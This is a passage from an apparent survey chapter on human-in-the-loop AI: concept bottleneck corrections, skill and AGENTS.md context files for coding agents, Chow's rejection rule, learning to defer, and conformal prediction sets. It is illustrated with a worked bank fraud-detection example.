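That fall is weak evidence of how good the network is, because the test images contained the same jelly. When Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background in the test images with the average colour of the training images, the original network dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. With a milder replacement, the average colour of the background alone, the scores were 81% and 87%. A second network, which used ordinary colour photographs, still relied partly on the background after the correction, and its score went from 89% to 87%.

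An operator has to notice that a model's reason is wrong before she can correct it, and people seem to care about wrong reasons. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated AI whose answers improved from 50% to 100% correct. Some also saw explanations that settled on the wrong rule, and they did not excuse this even though the answers were right. In recent work with language models, Zou and Liu warn that the weights a model suggests may reflect historical discrimination, which comparison with equally biased data will not reveal. When a weight affects fairness, they want someone who knows the field to check the reasons the model gave for it.

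If the operator marks a useful feature as irrelevant, the model loses real information. In an extreme case, Ross and colleagues penalised both of the rules that worked for their artificial images, and the network did no better than chance. A weaker penalty would let the model recover some of that information from the labels, but it would also let the model rely more on a feature that really is misleading. The operator's judgment may also depend on what she wants the model for. Schramowski and colleagues found that the jelly under infected leaves reflected light differently, so it was a reliable clue in their laboratory. It was a wrong reason only because sugar beet in a field does not grow on jelly. They left the effect of mistaken corrections for later study.

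## How can an operator supply knowledge to a model that is already trained?

Labels, priors and corrected reasons all take effect through training, so an analyst who learns something new has to wait for the next round before the model reflects it. She can act sooner if the system accepts her knowledge while it runs. In a concept bottleneck model, she can correct a concept the model has inferred about a single case, and with a language model, she can add what she knows to the input as text, both without changing the model's parameters.

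### Correcting a concept

An ordinary neural network gets from raw data to a label through thousands of intermediate numbers that mean nothing to a person. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that has two stages. The first stage, g, estimates a list of named concepts from the input x. The second stage, f, computes the label from those estimates alone:

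ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Suppose the bank's model estimates three concepts for each payment, all between 0 and 1, and combines them like this:

score = −4 + 3 × (device is not the customer's) + 2 × (payee has no link to the customer) + 1 × (amount is out of character)

The probability of fraud is 1/(1 + e^−score). For one payment, the first stage gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is −4 + 2.7 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 0.9 and the probability is 71%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank would block it. But the analyst sees a note that the customer registered a new phone at a branch that morning. She concludes that the payment came from the customer's own phone and sets the first concept to 0, without having to judge whether the payment is fraudulent. The score falls to −1.8 and the probability to 14%, so the payment goes through.

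Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and a severity grade from 0 to 3. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped a model that identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, though several groups of attributes had to be corrected to make a large difference. A program, not a radiologist or birdwatcher, supplied the corrections by looking up the recorded value of each concept, and it made no mistakes in the bird test. Koh and colleagues thought a radiologist and the model together might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would need studies with people.

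The design requires someone to annotate the training cases with concepts as well as labels, and it can reduce accuracy. The X-ray models were no less accurate than an ordinary network, but the bird model with separately trained stages got the species wrong 24% of the time before any corrections, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

### Leaks, gaps and false zeros

A concept estimate can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. If engineers train both stages together, the first stage may output 0.90 for an unfamiliar phone at noon and 0.93 for one at three in the morning, and the second stage may learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. An operator who corrects a mistaken estimate by overwriting it with 0 or 1 also removes the extra information.

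Koh and colleagues found that one X-ray model, trained with little weight on the concepts, became slightly worse when it received the true ones. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that corrections also increased the error on photographs of skin disease, unless the second stage had learned from true concepts instead of estimates. They suspect the cause was leakage combined with too short a list of concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty for surplus information in the concepts. With this penalty, accuracy rose steadily as the simulated operator corrected more concepts.

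The short list of concepts also limits the operator, who can correct only what is on it. When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the error on birds fell to zero, but the error on skin disease stayed at around 29%.

Researchers often make the mistake of entering 0 for any attribute they cannot see in a photograph, even though a black tern still has black wings when they are out of view. Shin and colleagues tested the practice on images whose concepts the model had already estimated perfectly, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. An analyst who can't find out whose phone it was should therefore leave the 0.9 unchanged, since entering 0 would mean that it was the customer's.

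A truthful correction can make a model's right answer wrong. The bird researchers cleaned their data by giving every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species showed. Some black terns have white underparts, but the model could name these birds correctly only if it wrongly described their underparts as black.

### Which concept to correct first

Operators won't check all 112 attributes for every bird, so Shin and colleagues compared ways of choosing which ones to correct. To halve the error, a simulated operator had to correct 43 attributes picked at random, but only 12 when it started with those with the most uncertain predictions.

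Asking the operator about the most uncertain concept can still waste time. In the bank's example, that concept is the amount, at 0.6. If the analyst investigates and sets it to 0, the probability becomes 57%, and if she sets it to 1, it becomes 79%, so the bank blocks the payment either way. Asking about the phone could reverse the decision. On the skin photographs, the best of the practical rules picked the concept whose correction was expected to change the output most. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) takes a similar approach when the operator can make only a limited number of corrections.

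When an operator corrects one concept, the model usually leaves related concepts unchanged, even if the correction is relevant to them. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a model that updates the related concepts too.

Newer versions work with looser concepts. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an operator can fix a prediction by deleting a mistaken "barbershop" concept. In tests that strengthened the correct concepts across whole test sets, a mild adjustment gave the best balance between fixing wrong answers and preserving right ones. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of numbers with a written caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. This result overstates the method's benefit because the experimenters took the concept from the correct class, and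 an operator who could do the same would nearly know the answer already.

### Knowledge as text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses its parameters and its context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The context is all the text available to the model at that moment, including instructions, the user's request, any documents and its own output so far. An operator can change these probabilities by adding a sentence to the context.

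A harness, the program that runs the model and assembles its context, can add an operator's text in several ways. It can load a whole file at the start of every session. Programmers keep such files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with a project's code. The harness can also offer "skills", which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the context at first holds only each skill's name and a short description. The full instructions enter only if the model selects that skill. For larger collections, a search program can compare the request with stored passages and copy the closest matches into the context.

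Unlike a rule built into a model's architecture, a written instruction only makes some outputs more likely, and nothing in the process checks the output against the instruction. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) describes a project whose context file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code, a programming agent, ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With the warning constantly in its context, it still did so 2.44 times. These figures are rough, because they come from a handful of tasks and Khatri found the result only afterwards. A permission rule outside the model could have blocked the command altogether.

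### Skill files

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that written knowledge helps. It tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skill files that people had selected, and used a program to check the results. Nearly all the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skill files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Among the fields, natural science gained the most, at 28.8 points. Gains were much smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), where models probably know more of the procedures already.

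On 13 of the tasks, the files made results worse, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, some steered the agent away from a better approach it would otherwise have taken, and some led it to software it could not debug. Long, exhaustive files added only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact files and 21.5 for standard-length ones. When three of the agents wrote their own skill files first, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no files, partly because the files contained mistakes stated confidently and partly because writing them took effort away from the task.

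Wording seems to matter too. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a small model succeeded on 26.7% of runs without a skill and 42.5% with the original text. A structured rewrite of the same skill lowered that to 29.2%, which erased most of the gain, though the margins of error are wide with only 40 tasks.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that the files in SkillsBench fitted the tasks too well. For a task about counting flood days at river gauges, three files between them supplied the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for the count. Li and colleagues had screened out files that contained the answer to a particular task, but these came close to a full set of directions. Liu and colleagues repeated 84 of the tasks while making the help less and less convenient. These are the results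 for Claude Opus 4.6:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The selected files, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| The selected files, to load or not | 51.2% |
| The selected files mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A search over 34,000 files, including the selected ones | 40.1% |
| The same search without the selected ones | 38.4% |
| No files | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit had gone by the last search, where two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse than with no files (19.8% against 21.8%, and 19.7% against 20.5%). This was partly because agents didn't open useful files. Given the choice, Claude loaded all the selected files in only 49% of runs. But Kimi opened files much more often, and ordering it to load them all did not improve its success rate, so unopened files can't be the whole problem.

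By December 2026, newer models had replaced all of these. Dong and colleagues plan to compare hand-picked skills with a searchable library on current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but as of November they had published only the study's design.

### Files about a particular project

Results for AGENTS.md files are much less encouraging. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. With the developers' file, the agents solved 2.4% more tasks on average, which could easily be chance. The average cost per task rose from $1.15 to $1.30 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.38 to $0.54 with GPT-5.2. On these tasks and 300 others, files the agents generated themselves slightly lowered the success rate and raised costs by 20% to 23%.

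The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the cost. But the project overviews that many of these files include did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

Khatri's results on 17 tasks were similar. Claude Code solved 53.3% without the file and 55.6% with it, while OpenAI's Codex fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, since he calculated that it would detect a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. The near misses he examined are more informative. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. Nothing in the file would have prevented this, because the agent lacked skill rather than information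 about the project.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that agents used fewer resources with an AGENTS.md file, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that they used more. On 124 small code changes, Codex took a median of 70 seconds with the file and 99 without, and produced 17% less text with it. Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the code was correct. Both studies ran Codex with closely related models, so the choice of agent probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Lulla and colleagues included only changes of at most 100 lines and files with certain kinds of content, and either restriction might explain it.

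Skill files and project files are both text in the context, so their results presumably differ because their contents do. A coding agent can read the project for itself, so a description of it adds little, but an agent can't work out an unfamiliar laboratory procedure that way. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to write down only requirements that the agent could not find elsewhere. At the bank, an agent with access to the payments database would gain little from a list of its columns, but a note that ticket resellers pay refunds from a second account might prevent a false alarm.

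### Finding out what to write

Operators don't always know which parts of their knowledge the machine lacks. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) used an agent to look for these gaps. A runbook is a set of written procedures for handling faults in a service. D'Antonio and Xie worked with a team at Amazon Web Services whose eight engineers took turns on call, and followed 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks.

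In the first phase, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 searched the runbook whenever a ticket arrived, examined the system's logs and posted an assessment, usually within 36 seconds and at about one cent per incident. The engineer remained in charge of the repair. In the second phase, after each ticket closed, another agent compared the first assessment with what had solved the problem, treated the difference as a gap in the runbook and suggested an edit. An engineer then decided whether to turn the suggestion into a change, which went through the team's usual review.

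During the review, the engineers rejected a suggestion to check a log file that did not exist in that part of the system. In another incident, the fault came from an internal library that the runbook did not cover. The agent retrieved a loosely related page that did not help, and the engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote the missing page.

The study's data give little support for D'Antonio and Xie's optimism about the system, although the engineers liked it. There was no control group. The weekly tables show 28 runbook changes for 77 tickets in the first phase and 21 for 155 in the second, so the rate fell from 0.36 per ticket to 0.14 after the gap-finding agent was introduced. D'Antonio and Xie suggest that busy weeks left less time for writing. They also report that incidents took less time to resolve, but averages calculated from their weekly figures show that automatic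 alarms stayed open for 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. The study shows that a team can run such a loop with few resources, but not that the loop produces a better runbook.

### Predicting the effect, and finding mistakes

Correcting a concept has a more predictable effect than adding a paragraph to a skill file. In the bank's formula, changing the first concept from 0.9 to 0 always lowers the score by 2.7, and the analyst can see the new probability before she commits to the change. In a more complicated second stage, the effect depends on the other concepts, but the model can still compute it immediately. To measure the effect of a new paragraph in a skill file, the bank would have to run the agent on many old cases with and without it. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would require 120 to 200 tasks.

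The correction is also lost when the case closes. If the customer pays someone else from the new phone that afternoon, the first stage may well give 0.9 again. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory to the model so that it can reuse a correction in similar cases. Written knowledge lasts until someone edits it, which is both its main advantage and its main danger. For example, a note that payments to established payees are safe would stay in the context after criminals had begun taking over those payees' accounts. D'Antonio and Xie had no mechanism for removing outdated advice, though some of their engineers asked for regular audits.

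A wrong concept value is fairly easy to find because the concept has a name, the value belongs to one payment, and a colleague can check it against the customer's record. If the concept values are right but the label is wrong, the fault lies in the second stage or in the list of concepts, and correcting concept values won't fix it.

Mistakes in text are harder to find, because a model will still produce a fluent answer from a file that contradicts itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a guide to a skill library that gave three inconsistent counts, and recommends that teams maintain such files as carefully as system settings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) found no general way to keep a library's indexes and priorities consistent as people add, revise and retire skills. D'Antonio and Xie's team kept its runbook under version control and reviewed every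 change, so the engineers could trace a bad instruction to the edit that introduced it. The team also recommends preventing an agent from reading its own earlier feedback, because it will repeat any wrong advice it finds there.

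## In what ways can an operator determine the output?

An operator can change the machine output by correcting a concept or editing a skill file. Under Hu and Dong's definition, she can also decide what happens to that output. Designers can give her this power in at least six forms, which differ most clearly in what happens if she does nothing, as she often will on a busy day.

### If the operator does nothing

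| Form of control | If the operator does nothing | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory approval | The output never takes effect | An AI agent prepares a supplier's payment and waits for a manager to approve it |
| Choice among candidates | No candidate takes effect | A program offers an air traffic controller three ways to keep two aircraft apart |
| Editing | The draft remains a draft | A model drafts a letter about a blocked payment, and a clerk rewrites it before sending it |
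| Limited time to veto | The output takes effect when the time runs out | The bank's model will block a payment in ten minutes unless an analyst objects |
| Later reversal | The output stays in effect | A filter hides a comment, and a moderator can restore it |
| Rules fixed in advance | The system keeps applying the rules | Reddit's AutoModerator deletes or reports comments that contain words the moderators listed |

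As described here, approval, choice and editing are gates in Baum and Laux's sense, and the other three are switches.

The forms also differ in how much the operator can express. A manager who rejects a payment has not told the agent what to do instead. A controller who picks from a list can't pick a good solution that the program left out. Editing gives the operator the most freedom, since the final output can contain things the machine never proposed, but it takes the most work. Many systems combine several forms. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a review written with air traffic control in mind, describes operators who choose between outcomes, ask what they represent, and refine them by accepting or rejecting the machine's suggestions. For AI agents, *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System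 for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a separate component to handle all requests for human input. It would send the proposed action and the agent's confidence to the person responsible, who could approve, reject or correct the action. For low-risk work, that person might only monitor.

An operator can reverse an output later only if its effects can be undone. The bank can lift a mistaken block after an hour, though the delay annoys the customer. But an analyst in Baum and Laux's asynchronous role, who reviews payments the day after the bank releases them, usually can't recover money that has reached a criminal's account.

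Inaction always has some result, even at a gate. If every block needs approval, an absent analyst lets fraud through. If every release needs approval, she holds up honest customers. The bank can work out which is cheaper. Suppose a missed fraud costs it $200 and a wrongly blocked payment costs $20. For a payment with fraud probability p, the average costs are

allow: 200p

block: 20(1 − p)

The two expected costs are equal at p = 1/11, or about 9.1%. A payment at 5% that nobody checks should go through, because allowing it costs $10 on average and blocking it costs $19. A payment at 50% should stay blocked, because blocking it costs $10 on average and allowing it costs $100.

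### Which cases should the operator see?

An analyst can't examine 10,000 payments a day, so the system has to select which ones she sees. The standard solution is Chow's rule, under which the machine refers a case to her when its own best decision would cost more, on average, than a review. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied character-recognition machines that could reject a character instead of guessing.

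At the bank, a review costs $4 of an analyst's time. If she is always right, that is the whole cost, whatever the value of p. A review is cheaper than allowing the payment if

4 < 200p, so p > 0.02

and cheaper than blocking it if

4 < 20(1 − p), so p < 0.80.

The bank should therefore allow payments with a fraud probability below 2%, block those above 80% and review the rest. At 30%, for example, blocking is the better automatic decision but costs $14 on average, so a review saves $10. The review range starts as low as 2% because a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a wrongful block.

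Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the analyst gets 10% of cases wrong, whether they are fraudulent or honest. A review then costs $4 plus a tenth of what a mistake would cost:

4 + 0.1 × [200p + 20(1 − p)] = 6 + 18p

The two limits become

200p > 6 + 18p, so p > 6/182 ≈ 3.3%

20(1 − p) > 6 + 18p, so p < 14/38 ≈ 37%.

The upper limit drops from 80% to 37% because, when a payment is probably fraudulent, most of her mistakes are releasing a fraud. At a 60% chance of fraud, blocking a payment without review costs $8 on average, while reviewing it costs $16.80, including the cost of her mistakes. If her error rate rose to 39%, no payment would be worth a $4 review.

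These calculations need calibrated probabilities. If the probabilities are wrong, the bank can apply the rule correctly and still choose the more expensive action. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability of fraud to a group of payments of which 5% are fraudulent. The bank allows them at an average cost of $10 each, when a review by the fallible analyst would have cost $6.90. Or suppose the model gives 50% to a group of which only 20% are fraudulent. The bank blocks them at an average cost of $16 each, when a review would have cost $9.60.

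The probabilities only have to be accurate enough to put each case on the right side of the limits for review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the simpler case in which both kinds of error cost 1 and a review costs 0.2. The machine then decides alone if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, so it makes no difference whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96.

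*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), which also allows the cost of a review to vary from case to case, notes that good probabilities are especially difficult to get from deep neural networks. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) considers exact probabilities impossible to get in practice. It describes a way to search directly for the pair of limits with the lowest total cost. The bank could do this using old payments whose outcomes it knows, and would need only a model that ranks payments well. The limits would go out of date if the mix of payments changed.

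### Learning when the operator is better

Chow's rule, as used above, applies the same analyst error rate to every payment. Suppose two payments each have a 30% probability of fraud. One is to a builder, and the analyst errs on such payments only 2% of the time because she can usually settle the matter with a phone call. The other is to a cryptocurrency exchange, where she errs 30% of the time. With an error rate of e, a review at p = 0.3 costs 4 + 74e, which is $5.48 for the builder and $26.20 for the exchange. Blocking costs $14, so only the payment to the builder should go to her. But with her average error rate of 10%, the calculation gives a review cost of $11.40 for both payments, so the rule sends her both.

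In learning to defer, a training program works out from data which cases the human handles better. The system consists of a classifier h, which gives a label h(x) to a case x, and a rejector r, which is 1 if the case goes to the human and 0 if it doesn't. With y for the correct label and m for the human's answer, engineers train both parts to minimise a joint loss:

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}]

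Here E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is the pair's error rate, which counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the human's mistakes on the cases she receives.

If asking her costs c, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the term r(x) · c joins the loss. On a particular case, keeping it then has an expected loss of 1 − P(model right), and deferring has 1 − P(human right) + c. So the case should go to the human when

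P(human right on x) − c > P(model right on x).

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the version without a cost. The formula treats all mistakes as equal, so the bank would replace the error counts with its $200 and $20. They also point out that the human may have information the model lacks, so she can outperform even the best possible classifier.

A training program can't easily minimise this loss, because an error count changes in jumps and gives no hint of which way to adjust a parameter. Mozannar and Sontag solved the problem in 2020 by treating "defer" as one more label, beside "fraud" and "honest". The loss for one case becomes

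−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

where the q's are the model's scores for the three labels, scaled to add up to 1. Training always pushes up the score of the correct label. It pushes up the score of "defer" only on cases where the human was right. In operation, the system defers whenever "defer" has the highest score. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best solution to this smoother problem is also the best solution to the original one.

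The method needs the description, the correct label and the human's own answer for every training case. The bank's archive will rarely contain all three. It holds the analyst's verdicts only on payments that somebody chose to send her, and if she blocked one, the bank may never have learned whether it was fraudulent. So she would have to judge a fresh sample of payments with known outcomes. A random sample of 1,000 payments would include only about ten frauds, far too few to learn which kinds of fraud she recognises.

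### When the operator changes

The rejector learns how accurate the analyst was when she gave her answers, but her accuracy can change. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A rejector trained on answers from both periods would send them too few cases in the early morning and too many in the late morning.

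Mou and colleagues let the rejector depend on time. One version learns a separate deferral score for each position in a working session. Another uses a network that carries information from case to case and is also told whether the expert's most recent checked answer was right. They tested both on small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. For the simulated expert with the sharpest decline, a standard system that did not account for the drift was right 90.4% of the time, compared with about 93.8% for the systems that did. The gains for the other two were about 2 and 1 percentage points. Gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, but with 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

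Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Without any feedback on the expert's answers, the system still reached 93.3% for the first annotator. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. In another test, on chest X-rays, the researchers took the fatigue pattern from a study of radiology residents and exaggerated it to make differences between the methods visible. That result is therefore weak evidence of how much a hospital would gain.

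The system observes the expert only on the cases it sends her, so if it has stopped deferring to her because she was tired, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. They also warn that records of an expert's hourly accuracy could be used to monitor her, and that a system which takes over when she seems unreliable reduces oversight when its own mistakes may go unnoticed. They want experts to keep the power to override it.

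### Narrowing the options

Under deferral, either the model or the operator decides each case alone. When the model instead outputs a prediction set, it rules out the unlikely labels and the operator chooses among those that remain.

The usual way to build such sets is conformal prediction. The designer picks an error rate α, and the sets C(x) then satisfy a coverage guarantee:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

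With α = 0.1, the correct label is in the set at least 90% of the time. Suppose the bank wants to sort suspicious payments into four categories: stolen card, account takeover, scam and honest. It takes 99 old cases that the model was not trained on and gives each a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the correct category, so a high score means the model did badly. The bank sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new payment contains every category with a probability of at least 15%. A payment with 55% for account takeover, 25% for scam, 12% for stolen card and 8% for honest gets the set {account takeover, scam}. If one category has 95%, the set contains only that category.

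The probabilities need not be calibrated, because the method sets the cut-off using the old cases. But it assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new type of fraud breaks that assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, so coverage could be 98% for stolen cards and 60% for scams.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from the varying size of conformal sets. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, or classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. On each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw conformal sets. Both kinds of set contained the correct label about equally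 often, and participants could answer with a label outside the set.

On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three fixed labels. On the Reddit comments, which had ten possible emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed labels. The conformal sets held 2.49 labels on average, and people did best when a set held only one. A later group received looser sets, with 2.77 labels on average, and scored 56.9%. The conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

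The model's first choice on the same comments was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better to copy it. The conformal set contained the right emotion in about 92% of cases, which means that in roughly a third of all trials people were shown the right emotion but chose another. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) identifies a likely reason: a set doesn't indicate which of its members is more credible. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the model's ranking to isolate the effect of set size, but a bank would have no such reason to withhold it.

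A stricter design forbids the operator to answer outside the set, so she is certain to be wrong if the correct label is missing. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared this design with a lenient one that let people leave the set. Their 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions about photographs, and those who had to stay within the set were more accurate. Presumably the others left the set more often when it contained the correct label than when it didn't. With the strict design, the bank can also choose α to balance how often the set omits the correct label against how many options the operator has to consider.

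*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a series of decisions. In a game about fighting wildfires, an AI agent scored the possible moves, and players could choose only moves whose score was within a distance ε of the best. At ε = 1 the player has a free choice, and near ε = 0 the AI makes the decision. An algorithm searched for the value in between that produced the best results. The 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. Those with narrowed choices did about 30% better than those without help and over 2% better than the AI alone, even though the AI was far better than unaided players. The small margin over the AI means the players were still contributing something, so a value of ε that works well for one group may not suit a more skilled one.

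The order can also be reversed, as in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), where the human proposes the set and the AI refines it. With high probability, the AI must keep the correct answer if the human included it and add it if she did not. An analyst who had narrowed a case down to two types of fraud would get a check for any type she had overlooked.

### Choosing in advance where the model may act

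In all these designs, the operator still handles individual cases, which is hardly possible on a large website with millions of decisions that each matter little. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested a way for people to decide beforehand which kinds of cases a model could be trusted with. The model handles those cases, and the rest go to people, to another model or to nobody.

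Their test was on moderating toxic comments, and keywords defined the regions. Moderators on Reddit already write rules for AutoModerator such as "report every comment that contains this word", but many swear words also appear in friendly comments. A conditional delegation rule reports a comment only if it contains the word and the model predicts that it is toxic, so it reports fewer harmless comments than either condition would alone.

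Lai and colleagues recruited 240 online workers. Half wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the model's training data, and half for Reddit comments, which were not. The workers searched for a word, read comments that contained it and decided whether to add it to their list, which needed at least ten entries. On each site, three groups saw the model's predictions. One of these groups also saw which words had led to each prediction, and another saw those words and a list of the words the model relied on most often. A fourth group had no model and wrote ordinary AutoModerator rules. All workers earned a bonus for toxic comments that their rules reported and lost money for harmless ones.

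The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On both sites, the model was more precise with the rules than without them. The model with rules also beat the ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was too weak there. Even when Lai and colleagues had the model report only comments with a predicted probability of toxicity above 0.93, just 58% of its reports were correct. They mention that the moderators of one Reddit forum had asked them to shut down an earlier version because of its false alarms.

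One of the most productive rules on Wikipedia was the word "you". It would be absurd as an AutoModerator rule, but it worked because the model was good at telling a personal attack from an ordinary remark to another person. The participants found this strength without any figures on the model's accuracy. The explanations did not help them write better rules. People who saw the list of the model's most common words worked faster, but many copied words from it, and on Reddit their full sets of rules were less precise than those of people with no model. One popular choice was a swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly.

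The study did not count toxic comments that fell outside the rules, so a person could score well with narrow rules that missed most of the abuse. That may be acceptable to volunteer moderators with little time, but not to a bank that loses $200 on each missed fraud. The bank could let the model block payments on its own when other banks have reported the payee's account, and send all other suspicious payments to analysts. This approach relies on the analysts' knowledge of where the model is strong, whereas Chow's rule relies on the model's probabilities to reveal where it is weak. The analysts would have to update their knowledge as criminals changed their methods.

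### Deferral with language models

Language models make deferral harder because their answers come without a dependable probability of being right. One common substitute is self-consistency, in which the system asks the model the same question many times and counts how often the answers agree. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) asked two small Qwen models each question 20 times. On school mathematics problems, the smaller model's agreement was close to calibrated. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, agreement was nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Below full agreement, accuracy hardly varied with the level of agreement.

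Saketos and colleagues set the penalty for an error at 1 and for an expert's review at 0.25. Ignoring any waiting time, an answer should then go to an expert if it has less than a 75% chance of being right. The smaller model's unanimous medical answers were right less often than that, but a system that took 100% agreement to mean 100% accuracy would never send them to an expert. On the medical questions, such a system's avoidable penalty was 20 to 65 times that of the best method that learned the true accuracies.

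Their rule extends Chow's by letting the cost of a review depend on how busy the experts are. The system defers if

cost of an error × (1 − accuracy at this level of agreement) > marginal cost of a review

where the marginal cost includes the delay that one more case causes to later ones. The same answer might therefore go to an expert when the queue is empty and straight to the user when it is long.

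The system has to learn the accuracies while it runs, and it gets feedback on an answer only when it defers. If the first few reviewed answers at some level of agreement happen to be right, a system that relies on the plain average may stop sending such answers for review and never correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is still compatible with the reviews so far. This estimate is low when there are few reviews, so the system defers more often, and it approaches the true value as reviews accumulate. The tests simulated the queue and assumed that experts are always right, but the bank's analyst has a 10% error rate.

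An agent can also ask for help and then finish the task itself. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, argue that the agent's uncertainty is the wrong measure for this purpose. What matters is the value of support, the probability that help would make the output materially better. An agent may be very unsure about something that the person can't answer either, or confident about a cleaning plan that ignores which of the owner's things are fragile. Their aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping the share of missed opportunities below a limit ε:

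P(agent did not ask | asking would have helped) ≤ ε

They prove that the best policy is to ask for support whenever its value exceeds a threshold. In practice, a separate program estimates that value from the text of the task and adjusts both the estimate and the threshold after each request. The program also asks at random in a small share of the cases that seem not to need support, since otherwise it would never learn when support would have helped.

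Kiyani and colleagues tried this on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, with three language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. At the same rate of missed opportunities, the program that learned from the text asked for help less often than the model did when deciding for itself, in all 12 combinations of task and model. A version that used only the model's stated confidence was erratic and sometimes asked more often than the model did. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may judge better when to ask. The help came from the datasets' own records or from a stronger model, so the tests don't include the human mistakes that shrank the bank's review band.

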